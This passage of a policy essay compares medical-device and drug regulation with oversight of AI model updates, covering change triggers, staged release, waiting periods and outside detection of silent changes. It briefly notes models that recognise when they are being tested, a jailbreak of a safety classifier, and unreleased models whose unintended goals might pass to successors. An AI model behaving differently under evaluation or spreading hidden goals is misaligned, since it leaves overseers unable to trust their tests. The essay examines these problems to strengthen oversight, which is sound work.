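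The public can't always see what the FDA agreed to. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 72 per cent of the plans publicly disclosed all four of the elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The industry's trade association, AdvaMed, called the guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for such plans, according to BioWorld's *AdvaMed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*. The FDA has proposed extending the approach beyond AI to devices in general in its draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

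### A plan for software that reads lung scans

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and a firm diagnosis sometimes requires a surgical biopsy, which can kill. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that the developers made under the plan.

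Version 1 used only the scan. The planned change would add a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath), and combine the two models' outputs.

The protocol required the new version to meet the same targets as the old one. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, had to be above 30 per cent, and its specificity, the share of other patients whom it correctly clears, above 80 per cent. Neither could be as much as ten percentage points worse than in version 1. The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

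| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because the lower end of each interval is far above −10. It caught three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, but those differences could easily be chance, so the test didn't show that it was better.

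The impact assessment for such a change would need to cover cases where a clinic has no breathing measurement for a patient. This was true for 29 of the 300, and in those cases the developers had the software fall back on version 1.

The protocol measures the ten-point margin from the version the FDA authorised. If each version only had to come within ten points of the previous one, sensitivity could fall from 41 to about 31 per cent in one update, and only the separate 30 per cent floor would stop a second update from lowering it to about 21. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this kind of slide biocreep.

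### What a general-purpose model's plan could contain

A developer could write this kind of plan for a safeguard, such as the Fable 5 classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions, which Anthropic retrained in August 2026. The list would contain one change, retraining on new examples. The protocol might require the new classifier to block at least 99 per cent of a secret set of dangerous requests, and to block fewer harmless ones than the version the reviewer had assessed. The impact assessment would have to consider people who disguise a dangerous request as a medical question.

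The rules for releasing an update would carry over best from medical devices to AI. An AI company can send a new version to a small share of users, log which version gave each answer, and switch everyone back if something goes wrong, while device makers often have to wait for hospitals to install an update.

Listing changes to the model itself is much harder, because a developer can't say in advance everything that further training will teach it. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which a company retrains a hospital monitor to raise fewer false alarms. The new version also turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable, which the old one couldn't do. The plan didn't mention prediction, so the company must file again before it can offer the feature. With a chatbot, users might discover a new ability whether or not the developer advertised it, so the review would have to come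 before release.

A device plan must also stay within the device's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A developer could instead promise that no updated version will score above a stated level on certain tests, such as how much it helps with cyberattacks. That promise would not cover dangers nobody had thought to test for. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an FDA plan does not give blanket permission for new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement. By that standard, each new version of Claude Opus would need its own review, though small updates between versions might not.

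Companies that build on someone else's model can't plan the changes that the other company will make to it. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists the unknown effect of a new base-model version among the unsolved problems of regulating medical devices built on language models. The AI Act has a similar rule on changes determined in advance, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes must be.

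### Three triggers for AI models

Abraham and Bucknall propose a system that doesn't require developers to foresee their changes. They object that current rules rely on words such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to how a model behaves. They suggest three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift past a threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or the model gains a dangerous ability that it lacked before | Full re-evaluation under Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk |
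| Behavioural drift | Responses to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Updated documentation under the EU Code |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The drift trigger can detect a change without anyone deciding whether it is an improvement. One way to measure drift is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and see how far the whole set of answers has moved. Another is to count how often the model still produces output in the requested format. A company whose software depends on that format would want to know if the rate fell, even if the model had become no more dangerous.

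DeepSeek's July 2026 update, which greatly improved its Flash model at computer work, would probably have set off the capability trigger. Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards would have set off the component trigger because it changed a classifier. Whether that change also required a full re-evaluation would depend on the safety tests. If they contained only plainly dangerous requests, the refusal rate might hardly have changed, even though ordinary users were getting many more answers. OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.4's image handling looks most like a component change, so a dated log entry would have been enough.

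The grading resembles the EU's classes for drug changes, but even the strictest grade is weaker, because Article 55 has the AI developer evaluate its own model, while a drug company must wait for approval before making a Type II change. The component trigger covers system-layer changes that a developer under SB 53 could leave out of its framework. However, it could also produce a very long log, because providers may often edit a system prompt or reroute traffic.

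No change trigger would have prompted a review of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, because the product was the same as it had been three days earlier. A regulator would also need some kind of monitoring, or a rule like the EU Code's that reopens a determination when new evidence appears.

Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open how to calibrate them. The size of the test limits how small a threshold can usefully be. If a model answers half of 400 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference between two equally good versions then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. Chance alone would push that difference past a five-point threshold about 16 per cent of the time. With 2,500 questions, this would happen less than once in a thousand comparisons.

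### Small changes that add up

Thresholds also let small changes through, and these can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator requires a full review when an update raises a model's score on a test of dangerous ability by more than five points. A developer could then release eight updates that each add three points, raising the score by 24 points without triggering a review.

| Update | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully reviewed version |
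|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed at launch | 50 | | |
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 | 3 | 6, so review |
| 3 | 59 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 6, so review |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 68 | 3 | 6, so review |
| 7 | 71 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 74 | 3 | 6, so review |

If the regulator compares each update with the one before, it never sees a gain of more than three points, so the model gains 24 points without a review. This can happen even if the developer isn't evading the rule, since frequent small releases are a normal way to build software.

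The solution is to compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, as in the right-hand column. The eight updates then trigger four reviews, and as long as each review comes before release, no version in use is more than five points above one that has been reviewed. Smaller updates trigger fewer reviews. If each update added one point, the sixth would be the first to cross the threshold.

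American device rules already work this way for a maker's own changes. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, the maker should compare a changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, and consider all the changes since then together. Congress put a similar safeguard into section 515C. The FDA explains that a company seeking to show that its device is equivalent to one with a change control plan must compare it with the version from before any changes under the plan.

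Even so, the comparison can drift from one clearance to the next. In the 510(k) process, the FDA asks whether a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate, which may itself have been cleared for resembling an earlier device. After several rounds, a device can differ greatly from the rigorously reviewed one at the start of the chain, a drift that Ong and colleagues call "predicate creep". Nearly two-thirds of the AI software devices on the market went through this process, and some of them had predicates that didn't use machine learning at all.

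A well-known failure of this kind is DePuy's ASR XL hip, a metal-on-metal implant that the FDA cleared in 2005 as equivalent to earlier hips, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. This one case does not show how often chains of clearances cause harm, and Ong and colleagues describe the mechanism without measuring its effects. They expect language-model products could follow the same path. A company could present fine-tuning, or a link to a document database, as a low-risk variation on an FDA-cleared product, although either can change the risks considerably.

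Comparing a model with an earlier version therefore works only if the earlier version received a full review. In the example above, a reviewer who asked only whether the model at 74 points was acceptably close to the version at 68 would have created another chain. The reviewer has to ask whether a model that scores 74 is safe enough.

### Training to the test

Once a test score determines whether a review happens, developers have a reason to manage the score. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for the reference tests while their models drift in ways the tests don't measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it.

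A more dangerous update can fail to trigger review even if the developer doesn't cheat. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate updates, all eight points more dangerous than the reviewed version, and scores each on the 400-question test. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 4.7 points below the true level. If the developer picks that candidate because it looks safest, it will appear only about three points more dangerous than the reviewed version, which is below the regulator's five-point trigger.

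Medical device makers have a milder version of this problem. The Fibresolve developers kept their 300 test patients out of the training data, but they had already used the same patients to validate version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their study a comparison of two versions, not a new independent validation. If later versions had to pass on the same 300 patients, the developers would gradually learn which designs suited them.

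Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders a set that the developer can't see, though they expect these measures only to reduce the problem. But changing the tests makes scores hard to compare, and the repair for cumulative change depends on comparing the model with an older version. A regulator could use a fixed test to measure change and a secret one to check the result. It would need to run the secret test on the last fully reviewed version too, which is possible only if the developer keeps that version available.

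## The case for permission in stages

Some facts about a product emerge only when people use it, however well a regulator guards its tests. Advocates of staged permission conclude that nobody can remove this uncertainty before release, so they would let a small group use the product first and admit more people only as evidence accumulates.

Testing AI models before release is also becoming less informative. *Joey KL's Shortform* argues that the newest models have become much better at recognising tests, so good results are less reassuring than they were. Joey KL wants developers to gain further assurance by also releasing models gradually, because they learn more from real use than from simulated use.

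A short calculation shows what it means for exposure to grow only as evidence does. Suppose N people use a product and none of them suffers a certain harm. If each user had a chance p of suffering it, the probability of this clean result would be (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N. The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3/N. If it then admits k times as many people, it should expect at most about

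kN × 3/N = 3k

cases among them. The size of the first group cancels out, so the limit depends only on how fast the group grows. After a clean stage, a tenfold expansion risks about 30 cases and a thousandfold expansion about 3,000. This assumes that the new users resemble the old ones, which is often untrue.

### Against a single moment of approval

Drug regulators have worked on permission in stages for longer than anyone in AI. Hans-Georg Eichler, a medical officer at the European Medicines Agency, and his colleagues set out the idea in *Adaptive licensing* (2012), objecting that licensing depends on a single yes-or-no decision. On the day of the licence, an experimental treatment officially becomes a safe and effective one, though nobody knows more about it than they did the day before. NEWDIGS, the MIT-hosted collaboration that coordinated the paper, calls this "the magic moment" in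 its slides. The slides also repeat an old complaint that the FDA approves drugs either too fast or too slowly.

*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) describes the alternative in more detail. The company and the regulator plan the whole sequence before the first licence. The company tests the drug in a narrow group, typically patients with a serious illness and no good treatment, and the regulator licenses it for them alone. The company then carries out agreed studies on an agreed timetable. The regulator revisits the licence at several points and can widen it to other patients, narrow it or withdraw it. Meanwhile, doctors are meant to prescribe the drug only to the licensed group.

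Eichler and colleagues insist that licensing a drug in stages does not change how much risk is acceptable. At every stage, the expected benefits must outweigh the expected risks for the patients who may take the drug. At the start, the regulator accepts less certainty about those estimates, relying on the balance of probabilities and close monitoring instead of the clear and convincing evidence that the conventional route requires. Eichler and colleagues expect patients to suffer less harm overall, even though the first licence rests on less data, because few people take the drug while the least is known about it.

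Their argument for starting early also applies to slow diseases. Each patient has a limited period in which a treatment could help. If the number of new cases is steady, each year of delay causes one year's worth of patients to miss that period, whether the disease progresses over months or decades. They therefore think that people with a slowly worsening illness have as strong a claim to early access as people with an aggressive cancer.

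### One drug, four decisions

Suppose 100,000 Europeans have a lung disease, which is severe in 5,000, moderate in 25,000 and mild in 70,000. A new drug slows the disease, but nobody yet knows that it also injures the liver of one patient in 1,000.

| Time | New evidence | Regulator's decision | Patients eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In a trial, 400 severe patients take the drug. They lose lung function more slowly, and none has a liver injury | License it for severe patients. The company must register every patient, track survival and run a trial in moderate patients | 5,000 |
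| Year 2 | The register shows five liver injuries. The drug also slows the moderate form | Require monthly blood tests and widen the licence to moderate patients | 30,000 |
| Year 4 | Severe patients live longer on the drug. The 5,000 moderate patients over 75 gain nothing | Narrow the licence to exclude those 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Year 6 | A trial in mild patients finds too little benefit to justify the liver risk | Refuse to widen the licence | 25,000 |

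The first trial had a 67 per cent chance of missing the liver injuries. After its clean result, the regulator could be confident only that the rate was below 3 in 400. At that upper limit, a licence for 5,000 people might have caused 38 injuries, and one for all 100,000 might have caused 750. At the true rate, the first stage causes five injuries, and a general licence would have caused about 100.

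A conventional trial that gave the drug to 3,000 people would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing the problem before sale, and would have injured about three of them. In this example the staged route injures a few more people but gives severe patients the drug years earlier. That is worthwhile only if the drug prolongs their lives, which the regulator learns in year 4. If the survival data had been bad, the regulator would have had to take the drug away from thousands of patients who relied on it.

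### The European pilot

In March 2014 EMA invited companies to try adaptive licensing, later renamed adaptive pathways, with medicines they were already developing. EMA's summary of the results, *Adaptive pathways*, reports 62 applications. EMA invited 20 companies to an introductory meeting and discussed 18 proposals in detail with other bodies, including those that advise health services on which drugs to pay for. Seven reached formal advice. RAPS's *EMA to continue adaptive pathways program as pilot* reports that six of these were for cancer (two), blood disorders (two), infections (one) and heart disease (one). EMA told most applicants to use the ordinary route.

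EMA concluded that regulators, advisers, doctors and patients could agree in advance on a plan for collecting evidence. However, the pilot ended before any of the drugs had a licence (Davis, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016, *“Adaptive pathways” to drug authorisation*). It could not show whether a regulator would narrow or withdraw a licence if the evidence was disappointing, which is the part of the scheme that protects patients. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, IQWiG, complained that EMA's report left out details of the seven cases and their planned studies (Medical Xpress, 2016). EMA rejected a call to stop taking applications until it had better evidence on how to use data from ordinary medical practice (Pink Sheet, *EMA Defends Adaptive Pathways Against Fresh Attack Following Pilot Report*).

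Health services remained doubtful. *Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in the Context of Adaptive Pathways* warns that uptake might stay limited without support from the bodies that pay for drugs. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* reports that a coalition of over 400 cancer patient groups backed the scheme, while payers in several countries feared it would shift risk from companies to patients.

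### Lower standards, and drugs that stay on sale

In May 2016, Garattini, Gøtzsche and other scientists sent the EMA an open letter, *Scientists voice concerns about adaptive pathways*. Several of them published with Davis and colleagues in the *BMJ* that August.

Their main fear was a lower standard of evidence. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in Phase II trials fail in Phase III, mostly because they are unsafe or don't work. Davis and colleagues infer that a drug licensed after Phase II has about an even chance of being unsafe, ineffective or both. That figure covers all drugs that reach Phase III, while EMA said it wanted to "pick the winners". But small, short trials tend to exaggerate benefits, so the drugs with the best early results will include many that are less effective than they appeared.

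Davis and colleagues cite bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis that the EMA approved in 2014. The approval relied on a surrogate outcome, an indirect measure meant to predict benefit to patients, although trial data suggested a fivefold higher risk of death. The company had until 2022 to deliver the study of long-term deaths.

They also doubted that regulators could withdraw a drug. Doctors often keep prescribing drugs despite official warnings, and can be slow to give up treatments that good trials have discredited, especially when money and reputations are at stake. Davis and colleagues think regulators who fail to act usually have the necessary powers but tolerate too much harm. If so, a better plan for collecting evidence would not help much.

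EMA had answered the open letter point by point in June 2016, in a reply also called *Adaptive pathways* (2016). It said that the scheme used existing types of licence and the same standard of benefit and risk as for other drugs, and that the plan for later studies would legally bind the company. EMA admitted that doctors had sometimes ignored restrictions, but cited two recent surveys as evidence that well-planned restrictions can work. Davis and colleagues considered the surveys too small to settle the matter. They also argued that companies often finish promised studies late, whatever the plan.

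### Vetted users first

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it far more easily than a regulator can change doctors' habits. It can also give access to one group of users at a time, as happened with several releases in 2026.

Anthropic began using its first Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and chose not to release it publicly, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. In June, the company offered Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to the public. In drug regulation, this resembled granting a narrow licence for a risky use and a broad one for a milder product.

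When US export controls barred foreign nationals, Anthropic had to shut everyone out because it had not verified its users' nationality beforehand and so could not restrict access to one group. A staged licence depends on being able to restrict use, so a regulator would need to settle how to identify eligible users before the first stage begins.

The launch of GPT-5.6 was more like a planned stage. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after sharing their names with officials. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI objected that this process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them,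 including cyber defenders. It made the model generally available to developers on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

These releases started with a narrow group, as in adaptive licensing, but lacked its published plan. Neither OpenAI nor the government announced what result in those 13 days would have led them to keep the model restricted. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's halt to some internal work. The company said it would wait until it had specified safeguards that met its "Critical" standard, but it had never published that standard. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the company ended a stage because of evidence or commercial pressure.

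Drugs and powerful AI models also differ in who gets them first. The first patients to get a drug are those who need it most, and they bear the risk in return for the possible benefit, whereas a developer first releases a powerful model to the users it trusts most, and the risk of misuse falls mainly on other people. Trusted users are also the least likely to behave as a criminal would. Two weeks with selected partners may uncover bugs and accidents, but if the developer wants evidence about misuse, it has to pay people to attack the safeguards during that time.

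### Risks before anyone outside has access

Permission in stages may need to start before public release. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that even before release, a company's own staff can misuse a model, the model may act against its developer's wishes, and thieves may steal its weights. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training begins.

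AI Futures Notes goes further, tentatively arguing that delaying public release can do harm unless the developer also slows its own use of the model. A company can use an unreleased model to automate its research and build a more capable successor. If the unreleased model has goals its developers did not intend, it may pass them on to the successor. A long delay also leaves outsiders knowing less about what AI can do and concentrates its power in a few companies. For models able to automate most AI research, the post suggests it would be better for companies to release them publicly before using them internally for that purpose, which would reverse the usual order of stages.

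The post concedes that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term. This matters most for biological weapons, where defence is harder than attack. Early public release would also help rivals speed up their research. There is still a reasonable case for restricting public access to some abilities, but the objection shows that staging only public access does not cover the developer's own use.

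### Anthropic's pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), announced what Anthropic itself would do.

News reports differ over what the company paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that it had stopped general releases of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also lists pausing launches among the steps Amodei described, but presents as the main news a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest part of its training. Both measures hold back a future model without restricting those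 already on sale.

Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend and respects human values. It was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to this and other safety work. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

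Six weeks is about three-quarters of the average gap between Claude Opus versions in 2026, so the delay is a real sacrifice. It is less clearly a stage, because Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is satisfactory. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) had already objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company leading the race should not be trusted to set its speed. Lifland (2026) welcomed the new steps in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but considered them far too small. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

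### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposed a fixed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, starting after it trains each model that "advances the frontier". This adds a stage that covers use inside the company, where METR and AI Futures Notes place much of the danger.

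A waiting period needs a starting point that outsiders can check. In one design, the developer files a hash of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code. The developer can therefore commit to a particular model without handing it over, and the auditor can later confirm that the released version matches the hash. The wait might begin at ten days and lengthen for more powerful models.

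Ten days is not long enough for a full outside evaluation. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. If the required wait had been ten days from the day of access, OpenAI could have released the model on 20 July, 12 days before METR shared those results. A short wait is better suited to checking a modest update to a model that testers already know.

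The filing rule would also need to guard against some evasions and side effects. A developer could file every checkpoint from a training run so that the wait for the one it chose had already expired. Starting the wait when testers receive the model would prevent that. A developer that found a fault during the wait and retrained the model would have to begin again, which gives it a reason not to fix small faults. A shorter wait for repairs would reduce that incentive. A hash of the weights does not detect changes to the system around them, so Anthropic could have loosened Fable 5's biology classifier without filing anything.

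### When the next version arrives first

Staged permission depends on the product staying the same long enough for evidence about it to accumulate. Drugs stay the same that long, but AI models may not. If a developer releases a more capable model every five weeks, and a regulator requires four weeks of use by vetted partners and then four by business customers before the public gets access, a newer model will be out before the public can use the current one.

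| Rule for a new version | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| It starts again and replaces the old version | Model 1 reaches businesses in week 4, and Model 2 replaces it in week 5 and returns to partners | No model ever reaches the public |
| It starts again, and the old version continues alongside it | The public gets Model 1 in week 8, Model 2 in week 13 and so on | The public is always one or two models behind |
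| It inherits the old version's place | The public gets Model 2 in week 8, after five weeks' use of Model 1 and only three of Model 2 | From Model 3 onwards, every new model goes to everyone on its first day |

If a new model automatically inherits its predecessor's permission, staging applies fully to a developer's first model and hardly at all to later ones. If every new model has to start again at the first stage, the regulator gets evidence about each version, but the gap between internal and public models widens, a concern raised in AI Futures Notes. The developer must also keep older versions running and can't point every customer's alias to the newest one.

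Drug regulators face a milder form of this choice with medicines tailored to one patient. Eichler and colleagues describe a proposal for antisense oligonucleotides, short strands of genetic material that can be designed to match a patient's mutation. One "master" product would go through the usual trials, and the custom versions would follow an easier path. Eichler and colleagues think this may be the only workable route, but they warn that a small change in the molecule can greatly alter its toxicity. Similarly, DeepSeek's July 2026 update to its Flash model kept the same architecture and size but was much better at computer work. A new version's descent from an approved one is therefore a poor reason to extend permission to it.

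A new version could inherit the permission of the last version to complete every stage if tests comparing the two show no material gain in a dangerous ability and no weaker safeguards. Otherwise it would go to vetted partners first. Restrictions should carry over too, or a developer could escape them by releasing a new version. Repairs to safeguards should go to everyone at once.

Stages for AI can also be much shorter than for drugs when use is heavy. If partners hold a million conversations with a model in a week and none causes a certain harm, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below three per million, at least for users like them. It therefore makes more sense to define such a stage by the amount of evidence collected than by its length. Harms that build up slowly, such as delusions that grow over weeks of conversation, still take time to detect. If a developer replaces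 its model every five weeks, each version may be retired before these harms become clear.

### A full examination before release

Approval regulation puts most of the burden of proof before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types to frontier AI. A company that planned to train a model above a certain amount of computing power would first need a training authorisation. Its application would describe the model, the timetable, the model's expected abilities and the company's security measures.

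While the regulator monitored training, it and the company would write a "certification basis", a list of requirements for legal release, and agree on an experiment to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that met every requirement would receive a deployment card with the conditions for its use, and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

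The stages in this scheme are stages of development, and it covers risks that a gradual public release misses, such as theft of the weights during training. Its weakness is that someone has to write a complete list of requirements and invent a reliable experiment for each, and *Certified Safe* names both among its main unsolved problems. Supporters of staged exposure doubt that anyone can do this for a general-purpose model, and Joey KL's point about models that recognise tests gives them another reason to. A more thorough list also makes a certificate take longer to earn, and the developer may have a newer model by then.

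*Certified Safe* opens with a case that favours the strict approach. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill tested a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A staged release would have reduced the deaths, but a simple toxicity test would have prevented them all. It is hard to defend exposing people to a product to learn about it when a test could have provided the same information first.

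That argument applies to AI wherever a good test exists, such as a test of whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen. It doesn't apply to harms that nobody has thought of or that appear only after long use. The deployment card could handle those, because it specifies the conditions of legal use. If its first version allowed only vetted users and listed the evidence required to admit others, it would work as the narrow first licence that Eichler and colleagues proposed.

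## Whether outsiders can tell that a model has changed

Suppose a hospital reports that a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice last Tuesday. Nobody can use the report to update a risk determination without knowing which version gave the advice. All four positions depend on being able to identify versions. A change trigger has no effect if nobody outside the company learns of the change. An assessor at a renewal has to test the version people are using, and a clean record during one stage counts only for the version that produced it. The developer normally knows which version it was running, but everyone else depends on what the developer publishes and what they can learn by testing.

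### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure with the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which are services such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI that run models from several developers. The scorecard has 29 questions for developers, on matters such as version names, change logs, notice before a model's retirement and safety tests, and four separate questions for hosts. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score. A co-author then audited that evidence without rescoring the companies.

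The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. All nine put version numbers or dates in their model names, but only five documented a way to pin a snapshot that would not change. Only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept change logs, which covered launches and prices well, but only two developers flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven also ran a chatbot, and none of those disclosed which dated snapshot was answering its users.

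The worst results were for chain of custody. In a criminal case, this is the record showing that the sample in the laboratory is the one the police collected. For an AI model, it would let an outsider trace an API answer to the snapshot that produced it, and then find that snapshot's safety evaluation. None of the nine providers made this possible. Seven published safety figures, but an outsider can't tell exactly what those figures describe.

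OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives scores for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers could choose a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor who repeated the tests and got worse results could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or had originally tested a different one.

Anthropic was the only provider to name the evaluated snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even this only a partial success. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each Anthropic model name has referred to one fixed snapshot, and according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the tests used the final released version. But some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report danger, but those figures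 don't describe the product on sale.

A model's behaviour can change even if its name does not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model behaved differently in August than in June under the same name, although Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing name. One component of the bias the researchers were measuring had halved, while a closely related one had not changed. They conclude that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers cannot control the software that serves the model.

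The Scorecard's individual answers are more informative than its totals. A long notice period before a model's retirement can earn three points, while a complete link between an API response and its evaluation earns only one. A second rater might have scored some questions differently, and the paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes to existing models' behaviour. Much of the evidence dates from about May 2026, and Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list. A low score shows only that the public could not check whether a company had changed its models, not that it had changed them secretly.

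### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders could try to fill these gaps by testing the models themselves, but six of the nine developers restrict this in their terms of service. Cohere bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and those clauses could also cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as restrictions, which makes their count broad, since an academic who tests a chatbot's safety is not obviously a competitor.

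In July 2025 Anthropic used a clause of this kind to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between direct rivals, but the same clause might also deter a small research group. Cohere has the plainest ban and also earned the highest share of the points available to it, 63 per cent, which shows that a company can publish a good deal about its models and still forbid anyone to check it.

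Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set time. The EU Code already protects some independent evaluators from retaliation, but only when they test the most capable models.

### Content hashes

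One host in the Scorecard sample, Replicate, labels each deployment with a content hash, which is computed from the deployment's contents, and keeps old versions available under their hashes. A tester who records the hash can request a bit-for-bit identical version a year later. If the hash has changed, the tester knows that the old results may not apply.

This shows that tying an evaluation to a specific model version is technically possible, and Replicate already does it for paying customers. Together AI also publishes the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights, which none of the other six hosts does. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other hosts leave out such information largely by choice.

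A hash of the weights doesn't reveal changes to the system prompt or filters, and the customer still has to trust that the host ran the file named by the hash. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, which would remove the need for that trust. But the proofs require the provider's cooperation and are slow. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites one system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

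### Comparing answers from two dates

Without a hash, an outsider can save a model's answers and compare them with later ones. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even if the model hasn't changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares whole samples of answers.

Suppose a tester collects ten answers to each of 25 prompts in March and repeats the exercise in June. A token is the unit of text that a model writes, roughly a short word or part of one. The tester works out how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. Say that two March answers agree at 30 per cent of positions on average, two June answers at 32 per cent, and a March answer and a June answer at only 22 per cent. The distance between the samples is

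0.30 + 0.32 − (2 × 0.22) = 0.18

If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 0.18 could be due to chance, a computer repeatedly shuffles the March and June answers together and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of 0.18 or more, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

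Gao and colleagues tried a test for detecting changes on open models that they had altered by storing the weights at lower precision or by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent, though it was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision. They then audited 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to an AI agent's choice of tools, which could reveal a change that its written answers did not.

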